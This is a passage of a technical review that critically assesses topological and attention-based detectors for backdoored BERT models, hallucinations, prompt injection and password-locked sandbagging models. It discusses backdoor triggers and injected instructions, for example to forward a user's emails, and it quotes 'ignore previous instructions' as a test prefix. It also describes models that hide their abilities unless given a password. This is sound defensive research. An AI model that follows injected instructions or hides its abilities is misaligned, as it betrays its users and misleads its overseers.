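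For each of BERT's 144 attention heads, the features are the persistent entropy of the barcode and two measures of its overall size, each computed in four dimensions. This gives 1,728 numbers per text. A text's score is its distance to the fifth-nearest normal example or its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre.

The baseline applied the same two scores to the CLS embedding, the final vector of 768 numbers that BERT produces for a marker at the start of the text. This vector summarizes the whole text. Pollano and colleagues ran everything with both the standard pre-trained BERT and a version fine-tuned to tell politics from entertainment. The table shows the AUROC, followed by the FPR95.

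| Unusual texts and features | Pre-trained, nearest neighbour | Pre-trained, Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, topology | 0.940 / 9.0% | 0.940 / 11.2% | 0.958 / 8.4% | 0.950 / 12.4% |
| Film reviews, CLS | 0.680 / 87.5% | 0.799 / 70.4% | 0.771 / 91.6% | 0.814 / 85.2% |
| CNN/Daily Mail, topology | 0.572 / 89.0% | 0.563 / 90.8% | 0.551 / 90.9% | 0.521 / 92.7% |
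| CNN/Daily Mail, CLS | 0.875 / 59.1% | 0.897 / 44.5% | 0.947 / 21.5% | 0.949 / 20.8% |
| Business news, topology | 0.527 / 92.9% | 0.543 / 92.1% | 0.570 / 92.3% | 0.568 / 92.5% |
| Business news, CLS | 0.580 / 92.1% | 0.638 / 87.8% | 0.884 / 43.1% | 0.885 / 42.4% |

The threshold here accepts most normal texts, so FPR95 is presumably the share of unusual texts that the detector misses. With the pre-trained model and nearest-neighbour scoring, the topological detector would catch 91% of the film reviews with a 5% false alarm rate. It would catch only 11% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 7% of the business news, little more than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

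Fine-tuning widened the gap between the CLS embedding and the topological features on the two harder datasets. On business news, the fine-tuned model's CLS embedding reached an AUROC of 0.885, while the topological features stayed below 0.6. Pollano and colleagues write that both approaches struggled with business news, but this is true only of the pre-trained model.

### Structure without meaning

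To explain the pattern, Pollano and colleagues looked at individual texts. The film reviews that the topological method flagged most confidently had odd punctuation. One contained long runs of dots, and another was a timeline of the viewer's reactions separated by asterisks. The texts it missed were similar to the normal ones in length and sentence structure but were about entirely different subjects. For example, the nearest neighbour of a report on a Porsche crash was an article about Donald Trump signing a bill on sexual assault.

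The CLS embedding led to the opposite mistake, accepting a film review that mentioned DVDs because it resembled an entertainment article about DVD releases. Pollano and colleagues conclude that the topological features reflect a text's structure but not its meaning, which agrees with earlier tests by Kushnareva and colleagues. This would also explain why fine-tuning on topics hardly helped.

Length may also explain why topology did well on the film reviews and badly on the other two datasets, since reviews are usually much longer than a headline and an abstract. A detector that only counted tokens might have had similar results, but Pollano and colleagues did not include this baseline.

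These results are discouraging for detecting triggers defined by meaning. A backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, like the one mentioned earlier, can be set off by ordinary sentences. Features that can't distinguish text about a car crash from text about a bill in Congress are unlikely to detect the change of subject. A trigger made of a strange string of characters would be easier to detect with these features, but it would also be easier to detect with a much simpler filter.

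The BERT models in these tests had no backdoor, however, so the features could only reflect how a normal model processes unusual text. A backdoored model has learned to respond to its trigger, and that response might change its attention patterns even when the text looks ordinary.

### Attention that moves to the trigger

In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained clean and backdoored BERT models to classify reviews as positive or negative. In one example, adding the word "entirely" to a glowing review made the backdoored model classify it as negative.

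Researchers looked for attention heads in BERT in which most tokens give their largest weight to the same token. In a clean review, that token was usually a separator (one of BERT's markers, a comma or a full stop). In other heads it was an emotional word such as "brilliant" or a neutral word. When the researchers inserted the backdoor trigger, most tokens in many of these heads gave their largest weight to the trigger instead, whatever the rest of the text said.

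Separator heads differed most clearly between backdoored and clean models. Depending on the dataset, at least one separator head shifted in 80% to 93% of the backdoored models but in no more than 1% of the clean ones. On IMDB reviews, backdoored models had about 47 separator heads on average, of which 14 shifted. Most of the shifted heads were in the last few layers.

Lyu and colleagues then disabled all the shifting heads to measure how much the heads contributed to the wrong answers. Accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 percentage points. This gain seems too small to support their view that the shift is the main cause of the backdoor's effect. The IMDB triggers had worked about 97% of the time, so a gain of 31 points would still leave about two thirds of the triggered reviews misclassified.

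Their detector, AttenTD, uses the shift to decide whether a whole model is backdoored:

1. Insert each of 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into a set of clean reviews.
2. Keep the words that change the model's answer on at least 90% of the reviews.
3. Combine the five most effective words into phrases and add these to the candidates.
4. Flag the model if any candidate draws the focus of its attention heads.

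AttenTD's accuracy was about 94% to 97% on four datasets, compared with 67% to 73% for the best of four other detectors. But the word and phrase triggers in these models seem to have come from the same published lexicon as the 5,486 candidates. AttenTD might miss a rare name or made-up word that isn't among them. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, also describes a later attack that manipulates attention during training and resists detection based on where attention concentrates.

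AttenTD uses simple statistics of attention and no topology. The shift in attention it relies on could still produce a topological signal, though perhaps a weaker one than it first appears. Suppose four tokens each give a weight of 0.7 to the separator. The graph is a star with four finite 0-bars of length 0.3. If the trigger replaces the separator at the centre and receives the same weights, the barcode doesn't change, because it doesn't record which token is at the centre.

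The barcode changes only if the strength of the attention changes too. If the four weights rise to 0.9, the bars shrink to 0.1. Lyu and colleagues found that attention became more concentrated in the shifting heads on every dataset, so there is probably a change for a barcode to detect. But recording which token receives the most attention would reveal the shift more directly and would also identify the trigger.

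All the triggers in these experiments were characters, words or short phrases. A trigger defined by a topic has no single token for attention to move to, so it may not produce a star of this kind.

### Larger models and unsupported answers

BERT is tiny by current standards. Most work on attention graphs in larger models concerns hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's answers. Detecting hallucinations is a different problem from finding backdoors, but this work shows whether a large model's attention graphs contain a usable signal about a single response.

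In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that answer questions about a supplied text or summarise it. Their method, TOHA, sets all distances between prompt tokens to 0, so the prompt acts as a single piece. The total length of the 0-bars measures how loosely the response is attached to the prompt.

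Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is 0.2 from the nearest prompt token, and the second is 0.3 from the first and farther from every prompt token. These distances add up to 0.5, and dividing by the number of response tokens gives a score of 0.25. This division reduces the effect of the response's length. TOHA averages the score over at most ten attention heads, which it selects using a small set of labelled responses.

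The method's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.96 across models and datasets, and it matched or beat the eight other methods in most comparisons. Its performance depended on adapting the graph to the question. When Bazarova and colleagues used the spanning tree of the whole graph instead, the AUROC on one set of conversational questions fell from about 0.9 to 0.75 for one model and 0.60 for another. A backdoor detector would need a similarly good choice of tokens to compare, which is hard to make when the trigger is unknown.

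While TOHA uses only connected pieces, *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) uses loops and follows them from layer to layer. It averages the heads in each layer and keeps only the strongest links. Links can both appear and disappear between layers, so ordinary persistent homology cannot compare the resulting graphs. *HalluZig* therefore uses an extension called zigzag persistence, which places the union of two neighbouring graphs between them so that each step only adds links or only removes them. A bar then shows the range of layers over which a loop survives.

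A classifier trained on these bars had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Just counting the loops present at each stage gave 0.74 to 0.77, so how long the loops last seems to matter. An earlier attention-based score reached 0.68 to 0.72.

Despite an AUROC above 0.8, the method caught only 27% to 46% of the hallucinations at a false alarm rate of 5%. It also learned from labelled examples of hallucinations, and someone looking for an unknown backdoor would have no such examples of the backdoor.

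These graphs can also be used without persistent homology. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) train a graph neural network on attention and activations together. They report that it consistently outperforms other leading methods and prove that it can reproduce earlier attention-based scores.

### Sandbagging and code-injection prompts

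*The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of concealed behaviour. The paper, which appeared at the student research workshop of that year's Association for Computational Linguistics meeting, examines attention in six small models: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ELECTRA, CodeBERT and DistilGPT2.

They put a prefix in front of ordinary prompts and compared the barcodes with and without it. For sandbagging, the prompts were Yelp reviews and the prefixes were warnings, such as that high performance might lead to extra compliance reviews. For code injection, the prompts were programming exercises and the prefixes were commands, such as to ignore previous instructions. They used 20 or 50 prompts per condition. They averaged the heads of a layer, usually the sixth, and then averaged the two weights for each pair of tokens.

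With either kind of prefix, the points for loops lay in a smaller region of the persistence diagram. With the sandbagging prefixes, the loops were also shorter-lived, and their number peaked at a scale of about 0.011 instead of 0.013. Tsai and colleagues call this "topological compression", a term from Fay and colleagues' work on clouds of hidden activations. The table shows the mean bottleneck distance between the barcodes with and without the prefix.

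| Model | Sandbagging prefix | Code-injection prefix |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0035 | 0.0048 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0052 | 0.0061 |
| CodeBERT | – | 0.0092 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.0021 | – |

The study describes differences but does not test detection. It has no classifier and reports no AUROC or false alarm rate. It also does not report the distance between the barcodes of two ordinary prompts, so it is unclear whether 0.0035 is large or within normal variation.

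Tsai and colleagues measured how attention changes when a text begins with a warning or a command. Their results do not show that any model was sandbagging, because the example answers in the paper are explicitly presented as illustrations and most of the six models are not designed to write answers. A model that has learned to hide its abilities, like the password-locked models described earlier, might behave quite differently.

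The scales are also puzzling given the paper's definition of distance, which is 1 minus the attention after rescaling so that the strongest weight is 1. A loop at 0.011 would need at least four pairs of tokens whose attention in both directions was within about 2% of the strongest weight in the table. This is implausible for real text. The figures would make more sense if the software had used the attention weights themselves as distances, so that the weakest links entered first.

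In that case, the length of the prefix might explain much of the result. Extra tokens spread attention more thinly, which lowers the typical weight, and they create more possible loops. The number of loops would therefore peak earlier and higher, as Tsai and colleagues found for sandbagging. A harmless prefix of the same length would have been a simple control, but they do not report one.

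## The shape of large language model activations under attack

The term "topological compression" comes from a much larger study that Fay and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They treat whole prompts as points, rather than linking the tokens of one text, and examine the cloud that thousands of prompts form inside a model. They report that attacks change the shape of this cloud in much the same way in six language models, and that a classifier can recognise the change without error.

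### From 62,000 prompts to 128 barcodes

Most of the study concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads on a user's behalf. A user might ask for a summary of a web page, and the page might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's emails to a stranger. Unlike a backdoor, this attack doesn't require tampering with the model. It works because current models can't reliably tell data from instructions.

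The prompts come from TaskTracker, a test set of more than 62,000 examples. Each example combines a user's request with a block of retrieved text. In the "poisoned" examples, the block also contains a second task, taken from a collection of harmful requests or jailbreaks. The six models are Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Phi-3-medium (14 billion) and Llama 3 70B. All date from 2023 or 2024 and are much weaker than today's leading models.

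For each model, Fay and colleagues choose five layers, from the first to the last in Mistral 7B, and do the following at each one:

1. Draw 64 groups of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 groups of 4,096 poisoned ones.
2. Represent each prompt by the activation vector of its last token, which can draw on everything before it.
3. Compute each group's 0-bars and 1-bars from the ordinary straight-line distances between these vectors, and reduce the barcode to 41 statistics.
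4. Discard statistics that correlate strongly with one already kept. For Mistral 7B, this leaves between four and nine, depending on the layer.
5. Train a logistic regression on 70% of the groups and test it on the rest.

Each barcode takes about 37 seconds to compute on a modern graphics processor. The classifier labelled every test group correctly at every layer of all six models.

### A wider cloud with fewer loops

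Topological compression means that in the poisoned groups, the 0-bars end later, there are fewer loops, and the remaining loops last longer. The name is slightly confusing, because the later ends of the 0-bars mean that the points are farther apart. The cloud gets wider, and only the number of small features shrinks.

*Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, compares averages for the loops between poisoned and clean prompts. The table shows how much higher or lower each average is for the poisoned prompts, apparently in groups of 1,000.

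| Layer | Mistral 7B, birth | Mistral 7B, lifetime | Mistral 7B, number | Phi-3-mini, birth | Phi-3-mini, lifetime | Phi-3-mini, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | 0.0000 | −4 | −0.0011 | +0.0002 | −4 |
| 8 | +0.029 | +0.0002 | −119 | +0.452 | +0.015 | −59 |
| 16 | +0.238 | +0.005 | −155 | +1.783 | +0.047 | −49 |
| 24 | +0.569 | +0.012 | −154 | +6.202 | +0.143 | −117 |
| 32 | +14.738 | +0.318 | −166 | +1.009 | +0.041 | +136 |

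Clean and poisoned prompts show almost no difference in layer 1. From layer 8 onwards, the loops of poisoned prompts form later and last longer than those of clean prompts in both models. Poisoned prompts also have fewer loops, except in the last layer of Phi-3-mini, where they have 136 more.

The published version lists two more exceptions. In the last layer of Mixtral, the loops of poisoned prompts are shorter-lived. In Llama 3 70B, the number of loops rises in some layers and falls in others. The only effect that holds in all six models is that 0-bars die later.

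The mean death of the 0-bars is also one of the two statistics the classifier relies on most, along with the number of loops. The most consistent sign of an attack is therefore that the activations are more spread out. Fay and colleagues point out that 0-bars and loops correlate strongly in their data, so the mean death also carries information about loops. But this correlation could equally mean that loops add little to a simple measure of spread.

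Spread might also explain the longer loops, because doubling every distance in a point cloud doubles the births, deaths and lifetimes of its loops. It doesn't change how many loops there are, so the number of loops is better evidence of a real change in shape, but it is also the measure with exceptions in two of the six models.

The activations of poisoned prompts may also be more spread out simply because each prompt contains two unrelated tasks, which would make the prompts differ more from one another than clean ones do. A good control would be to add harmless second tasks to the clean prompts and see whether their activations spread out by the same amount.

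### Instructions that the model refuses or ignores

Ideally, a monitor would distinguish injections that work from those that fail. Fay and colleagues address this with another measure, the local dispersion ratio, which does not use persistent homology. They take the change in a prompt's activations when the model reads the retrieved text, find the 30 most similar changes among other prompts, and measure how these vary in each direction. The ratio is the total variance in all other directions divided by the variance in the main one. For example, variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a ratio of (2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Raising the largest variance to 8 lowers the ratio to 0.5, because the changes then lie closer to a single line.

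They then grouped the poisoned prompts by how the model responded. In the middle layers, the ratio was higher than for clean prompts both when the model carried out the injected instruction and when it ignored it, and lower when the model refused. A high ratio therefore doesn't show that an attack has succeeded.

These differences are probably overestimates. Fay and colleagues tried several numbers of neighbours and chose 30 because it gave the largest gap between clean and poisoned prompts. The ratio could give each prompt its own score, but they compared only the averages.

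### Perfect accuracy on groups

The perfect accuracy applies to distinguishing a group of 4,096 poisoned prompts from a group of 4,096 clean ones. This is far easier than classifying a single prompt, because averaging over thousands of prompts removes most of the random variation.

Suppose some property averages 0.1 standard deviations higher in poisoned prompts than in clean ones. If its values are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the two averages would classify only 52% of single prompts correctly. The mean of 4,096 prompts varies 64 times less (√4,096 = 64), so the same difference becomes 6.4 standard deviations, and the halfway threshold would classify 99.9% of groups correctly. Almost any property that differs slightly between the two datasets, such as prompt length, could therefore give a nearly perfect score.

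The advantage nearly disappears if attacks are rare. If only 1% of the prompts in a group were poisoned, the difference between this group and a clean one would shrink from 6.4 standard deviations to 0.064, and accuracy would fall to about 51%. Barcode statistics are not simple averages, so a few distant points might affect them more than this, but Fay and colleagues train and test their classifier only on groups that are entirely clean or entirely poisoned.

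The training and test groups also share most of their prompts. The 128 groups at each layer contain 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 draws from about 62,000 examples, so each example appears more than eight times on average. If half of the examples are poisoned, the chance that a given prompt is missing from all 45 or so training groups of its kind is

(1 − 4,096/31,000)^45 ≈ 0.0017.

About 99.8% of the prompts in a test group would therefore also occur in the training groups. The result shows that these two collections of prompts form clouds of different shapes, but not that the classifier would recognise new prompts of the same kind, let alone a new kind of injection. A stricter test would split the prompts into training and test sets before forming the groups, and use some types of attack only in testing.

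### Linear classifiers on single prompts

Fay and colleagues compare the barcodes with three linear classifiers, which they train to distinguish 1,000 clean activations from 1,000 poisoned ones. Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that best separates the two class averages relative to the variation within each class. A linear support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The third classifier is logistic regression on the raw activations. The table shows their accuracy.

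| Layer | Discriminant analysis, one prompt | Support vector machine, one prompt | Logistic regression, one prompt | Barcodes, 4,096 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They conclude that the barcodes generally do better, especially in early layers. But the linear classifiers have a much harder task, since they classify one prompt at a time. Discriminant analysis makes one error in 200 prompts at layer 1 and none at the other layers. Averaging its scores over a group of 4,096 prompts would almost certainly give perfect accuracy at layer 1 too.

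The barcodes look better against classifiers that receive activations an autoencoder has compressed to 128 numbers. Logistic regression and the support vector machine then reach only 0.62 to 0.81 in the first three of the five layers. Discriminant analysis still reaches at least 0.995, so the 128 numbers still contain the information needed for classification.

The high accuracy at layer 1 also suggests that the two sets of prompts differ superficially. A model has done little processing after one layer, so the classifier may be detecting wording or length more than any effect of the attack on the model's reasoning.

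Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods can separate the prompts with high accuracy. They write that they aim to interpret the difference and use the classifier mainly to learn which features of the shape matter. They present the two approaches as complementary because a linear classifier finds a direction specific to one model, while barcodes from different models are directly comparable.

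This is a reasonable goal, and a geometric effect common to six models would be interesting even if it were useless for detection. But a topological interpretation also needs to do better than simpler ones. The obvious alternatives are the average distance to the nearest neighbour and the average size of the activations, and the table includes neither as a baseline. For someone who wants to detect prompt injections and has labelled examples, discriminant analysis is clearly the better choice based on this comparison.

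### A barcode for every prompt

The study's neuron-level analysis, described earlier, gives each prompt its own barcode instead of using groups of prompts. It does this by plotting every neuron's activation in one layer against its activation in another. For example, a neuron with an activation of 0.5 in layer 10 and 0.6 in layer 11 becomes the point (0.5, 0.6).

Fay and colleagues computed these barcodes for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts on each of three models. Their main measure is the total persistence of the loops, which they interpret as the complexity of the information passing between the layers. In Mistral 7B, this total starts out higher for clean prompts, but from about layer 12 it is higher for poisoned ones.

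The researchers also repeated the analysis after randomly reordering the neurons, so that each point combined the activations of two unrelated neurons, and the difference between clean and poisoned prompts disappeared. The method therefore measures something about how individual neurons change from layer to layer, beyond the overall distribution of their activations. The signal also weakened when the two layers were farther apart, and at a distance of ten layers it largely overlapped with the reordered control.

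The pattern varies between models. In Llama 3 8B, total persistence is higher for clean prompts at first, then becomes higher for poisoned prompts at about layer 15 or later. In Phi-3-mini, it is higher for clean prompts in every layer. The pattern also doesn't fit neatly with topological compression, because in the later layers of Mistral and Llama, poisoned prompts have more total persistence by this measure but form a simpler cloud when each prompt is a point.

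Fay and colleagues report averages over 1,000 prompts but no detection rate for single prompts. Averages can differ significantly even when the two distributions overlap almost completely. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would be significant (p ≈ 0.025), but the AUROC for single prompts would be only 0.53. They already have 2,000 barcodes per model for each pair of layers, so calculating the actual AUROC would take little extra work.

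They do suggest how a defender without labels could choose which layers to monitor. In Mistral 7B, they ranked the pairs of neighbouring layers by how much the total persistence of loops varied across all prompts. Four of the top five pairs were also among the five with the largest difference between clean and poisoned prompts. Across all pairs, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.78 in Mistral, 0.93 in Llama 3 8B and 0.50 in Phi-3-mini.

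This result depends partly on the fact that half of the prompts were poisoned. If a share p of the prompts is poisoned, the two averages differ by Δ and each kind has variance σ², the overall variance is

σ² + p(1 − p)Δ².

When half the prompts are attacks (p = 0.5), the difference Δ between the averages adds Δ²/4 to the variance, so a large difference raises the variance substantially. When one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the difference adds about Δ²/1,000, or 250 times less. The ranking might still work if the most informative layers also vary most among clean prompts, but an experiment with equal numbers of clean and poisoned prompts can't show that.

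Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026), in *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)*, make the same practical criticism of the group-level method, that it needs batches of similar prompts and so can't assess a single response or work in real time. Their method computes a barcode from the embeddings of a single response. They remove one piece of the retrieved text at a time and measure how much the response's barcode changes at each layer. They take the piece whose removal changes the barcode most to be the main source of the response.

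This method identified the right entry in logs from a real cyberattack more than 97% of the time on average across four models, which shows that the barcode of one response can carry useful information. But Fayyazi and colleagues use the barcode to find which source influenced an answer, and do not test whether it can detect an injection or a backdoor. No one appears to have published a test of either of Fay and colleagues' methods on single prompts.

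### Password-locked models

The experiment on password-locked models is more relevant to concealed behaviour because it changes the model itself. Fay and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the 3,347 questions and kept only those that the original models could answer. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on two copies of each training question, one with the password and the correct answer, the other with a wrong answer and no password. They recorded activations on held-out questions with and without the password.

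Logistic regression again perfectly separated the locked state from the elicited state (with the password), but the direction of the difference was less consistent than for prompt injection. The table shows how much higher or lower each average is in the elicited state than in the locked state.

| Layer | Llama 3 8B, birth | Llama 3 8B, lifetime | Llama 3 8B, number | Mistral 7B, birth | Mistral 7B, lifetime | Mistral 7B, number |
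|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.013 | −0.0005 | +3 | −0.005 | −0.0002 | +27 |
| 8 | −0.343 | −0.013 | +28 | −0.193 | −0.006 | +14 |
| 16 | −0.048 | +0.002 | +135 | +0.039 | −0.004 | +11 |
| 24 | −0.117 | −0.004 | +62 | +0.672 | +0.032 | 0 |
| 32 | −0.975 | −0.071 | +28 | +14.645 | +0.650 | +9 |

In Llama, the locked state looks compressed at every layer, with fewer loops that form later and last longer, except that loop lifetimes are slightly shorter at layer 16. Mistral shows the same pattern in layers 1 and 8, but the differences in birth and lifetime then reverse. In its last layer, the elicited state's loops form much later and last longer, as under compression, but there are also slightly more of them, so neither state shows the full signature.

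In Mistral, a higher mean death of the 0-bars pushes the classifier towards "elicited" in every layer except the first. A figure caption in the Llama results describes a similar effect in three layers. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the elicited state has earlier loops. The caption names Mistral instead of Llama, so it may contain a copying error.

### One signature or several

Fay and colleagues report that prompt injection and backdoor fine-tuning both produce the same signature, compression. Whether the password experiment supports this depends on which state counts as the attack. Arguably it is the locked state, because that is when the model hides its ability. If so, Llama fits the claim, but the later layers of Mistral do not.

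Alternatively, one can treat the password as a trigger, like an injected instruction, and expect compression when it is present. The late layers of Mistral partly match this expectation, but Llama shows the opposite pattern. Neither interpretation fits both models, so a defender who found compression in an unfamiliar model would not know whether it indicated a trigger, the absence of one, or nothing unusual.

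The evidence points to a common pattern for one dataset of prompt injections, while two password-locked models each differ in their own way. A logistic regression does not reveal this inconsistency because it learns the direction of each difference separately for every model and layer, so it can reach perfect accuracy whether or not the models have anything in common.

The password could also separate the groups by itself. Only the elicited prompts contain it, and extra text changes the activations of almost any language model. The change will usually vary a little between questions, so it can alter the barcode, whereas an identical shift for every question would not. Even a small effect is enough to separate large groups.

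Two controls would help to settle this:

- Run the original models, before fine-tuning, on the same questions with and without the password. If the barcodes differ just as much, the difference has nothing to do with hidden ability.
- Give the locked models a wrong password of the same length. The model should stay locked, so any remaining difference from the correct password would reflect the unlocking.

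Fay and colleagues report neither control. An evaluator also couldn't make their comparison, because someone who suspects a model of sandbagging doesn't know the password and sees only the locked state. The evaluator would need to tell a locked model from one that lacks the ability, and the experiment doesn't include a model that lacks it.

### Too few questions for groups of 4,096

The main procedure uses groups of 4,096 prompts, but the activations come from a held-out part of a set of 3,347 questions. If each question supplies one activation per state, each group must contain repeats.

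Drawing 4,096 times at random from all 3,347 questions would give about 2,360 different ones on average. If only a fifth of the questions were held out, each group would contain all or nearly all of those roughly 670 questions. The 64 groups in each state would then be nearly identical copies of one cloud, and the classifier would only have to tell apart two clouds it had already seen.

The figures in the table probably come from smaller groups. An appendix to *Holes in Latent Space* describes 300 groups of 1,000 activations for each condition. This fits the average differences in the number of loops, which are all multiples of 1/300 and mostly not multiples of 1/64. Smaller groups reduce the problem but don't remove it, because 300 groups of 1,000 contain 300,000 draws from at most a few thousand questions. The perfect accuracy on password-locked models is therefore even weaker evidence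 than the result on prompt injections.

### How ordinary fine-tuning moves the barcode

No one seems to have independently replicated any of these results. The closest follow-up is *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the original study and uses the same 41 statistics. It examines how the cloud of activations changes during ordinary fine-tuning, without an attack.

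Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. They trained each model separately on helpful answers, harmless answers and a mixture of both, from a standard dataset of human preferences. Training lasted 300 steps for the two smallest models and 400 for the others. At regular intervals, they collected last-token activations for three kinds of prompt, using 250 fixed prompts of each kind. They then drew 64 overlapping groups of 160 activations from each set and computed barcodes from these groups.

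They measure how fast the shape changes using the Wasserstein distance between the loop barcodes at successive checkpoints. Like the bottleneck distance, it pairs the bars of two barcodes, but it combines the differences from all the pairs instead of taking only the largest. They then calculate what share of the total change happens in the first third of training. If the distances over six intervals were 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, this share would be 8/12, or 67%, compared with 33% if the shape changed at a steady rate.

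Most of the movement came early. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, the early share of movement was significantly higher than with the checkpoints in shuffled order. The movement peaked at step 15 or 20 in Gemma, and at step 5 or 10 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral. Repeating the early part of training with three random seeds gave almost the same curves in the three models tested.

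Fine-tuning lowered the persistent entropy of the 0-bars in the three models that had only been pre-trained, a change Malhotra and colleagues also call compression, but raised it in Phi-3-mini, which had already been tuned to follow instructions. They conclude that a model's starting point matters more than its size, but they tested only one instruction-tuned model, and it belongs to a different family from the other three.

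A group of 160 points has 159 finite 0-bars, so its entropy can't exceed ln 159, or about 5.07. Malhotra and colleagues found that random points from a normal distribution with the same number of dimensions have an entropy of about 5.07, close to the values in the fine-tuned models. The 0-bars must therefore be almost equal in length in both cases, and the reported changes in entropy are small and near the maximum.

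The same random points produced about 238 loops. High-dimensional noise can thus create hundreds of loops even when the data has no meaningful rings, so the loop counts in the attack study call for caution. Malhotra and colleagues respond by analysing all 41 statistics together, but their finding about the direction of change depends on the entropy alone.

They also compared the barcodes with simpler measures of the same clouds: the movement of the centre, the total variance and the average distance between points. All three showed the early burst of change. In Gemma, the variance and the movement of the centre settled by about step 35, while the loop barcodes kept changing. This suggests that loops contain extra information, though part of the continuing change could be noise in the many short bars.

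Evidence that different training goals leave different traces is weaker. At the end of training, some loop statistics differed considerably between the helpful, harmless and mixed versions, but each version had only one full run, too few for a valid significance test. Early in training, where each version had three runs, the tests found no difference between the goals (p = 0.92 to 0.998). All three goals moved the barcode in a similar direction, and harmless training usually moved it farthest.

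The barcodes of the three pre-trained models changed substantially, even though the models continued to refuse only about 2% to 3% of harmful requests. This is mildly encouraging for detecting hidden changes, because a test of refusals alone would have missed this one. But Malhotra and colleagues found that the probabilities the models assigned to the next token changed at almost the same time as the barcodes. The barcodes changed fastest one checkpoint before the probabilities did in five of nine comparisons, and at the same checkpoint in the other four.

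Malhotra and colleagues are also more careful about overlapping groups. They show that treating the 64 groups as independent greatly exaggerates statistical significance, so they average the groups and count each combination of model, layer and checkpoint as one observation. By this standard, the 38 or so test groups at each layer in the attack study amount to far fewer than 38 independent tests.

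The main difficulty for a defender is that harmless training also changes the barcode, and in different directions in different models. A defender who compared a suspect model with its original version could see a large change and still not know whether a backdoor or an ordinary update caused it. To tell these apart, the defender would need examples of the same original model after several kinds of harmless fine-tuning.

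## Computing cost and false alarms in continuous monitoring

A monitor for a deployed model has to compute barcodes fast enough to keep up with traffic, whereas researchers can wait an hour for theirs. Someone also has to investigate every alarm. Both requirements are harder to meet when the detector checks individual prompts than when it checks the model once before release.

### Where the cost arises

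The first step in computing a barcode is to find the distance between every pair of points. A cloud of 4,096 points has about 8.4 million pairs. If each point has 4,096 coordinates, the distances take about 34 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor (GPU) can do in well under a second.

The next step involves triangles, which determine when loops fill in. A cloud of n points has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triangles, so 100 points have 161,700 and 4,096 points have about 11.4 billion. At 8 bytes per triangle, a list for 4,096 points would take up about 92 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on each GPU that Fay and colleagues used. The number of triangles grows with the cube of the number of points, so doubling the points gives about eight times as many. Fay and colleagues describe the computation as growing with the square, which is true of the distances but not of the triangles.

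The last step, matrix reduction, can take time proportional to the cube of the number of simplices. In *Worst-Case Examples for the Computation of Persistent Homology*, Çetin and Yalçın (2026) construct strips of triangles that force the standard algorithm to do this much work, and show that modified versions of these strips can arise from real point clouds. The number of triangles grows as the cube of the number of points, n, so the worst case could grow as n⁹, and doubling the points could multiply the work by 512. In practice the calculation is usually far faster, because nearly all the matrix entries are zero.

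Finding holes of higher dimension takes much more computation. Pollano and colleagues compute features up to dimension three, which requires simplices with five corners. A text of 100 tokens has about 75 million of these for each of BERT's 144 attention heads. The one example whose features they print had none in dimensions two and three.

### How Ripser avoids storing the triangles

Bauer (2019), in *Ripser*, describes a widely used program that recomputes triangles when it needs them. It numbers the points from 0 and gives the triangle with corners i > j > k the number

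C(i, 3) + C(j, 2) + k,

where C(i, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from i. The triangle with corners 5, 3 and 0, for example, gets the number 10 + 3 + 0 = 13. No two triangles share a number, so the program can work out the corners from the number and look up the three distances. Recomputing also turned out to be faster than storing, because fetching data from memory takes longer than simple arithmetic.

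Ripser also transposes the usual matrix, so each column lists the triangles that contain one edge rather than the three edges of one triangle. This gives the same barcode, but 4,096 points require at most 8.4 million columns instead of 11.4 billion. Ripser can also skip the edges of the minimum spanning tree, because they create no loops.

Most of the remaining columns need no reduction. A ring of three edges fills in as soon as it closes, so it never produces a bar. Ripser therefore looks for an edge and a triangle where the edge is the triangle's longest and the triangle is the first to contain that edge. Bauer calls these two an apparent pair. Ripser can identify the pair from the nearby distances, without adding any columns together.

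In a test with 2,000 points from a 3D scan, all but 576 of the 1,386,646 pairs were apparent. Ripser took 2.4 seconds and used 97 MB of memory on a desktop computer, while another program, Eirene, took 95 seconds and used 8 GB. High-dimensional activations may require more computation. The 160 random points that Malhotra and colleagues used as a control produced about 238 loops, roughly five times as many per point as the scan.

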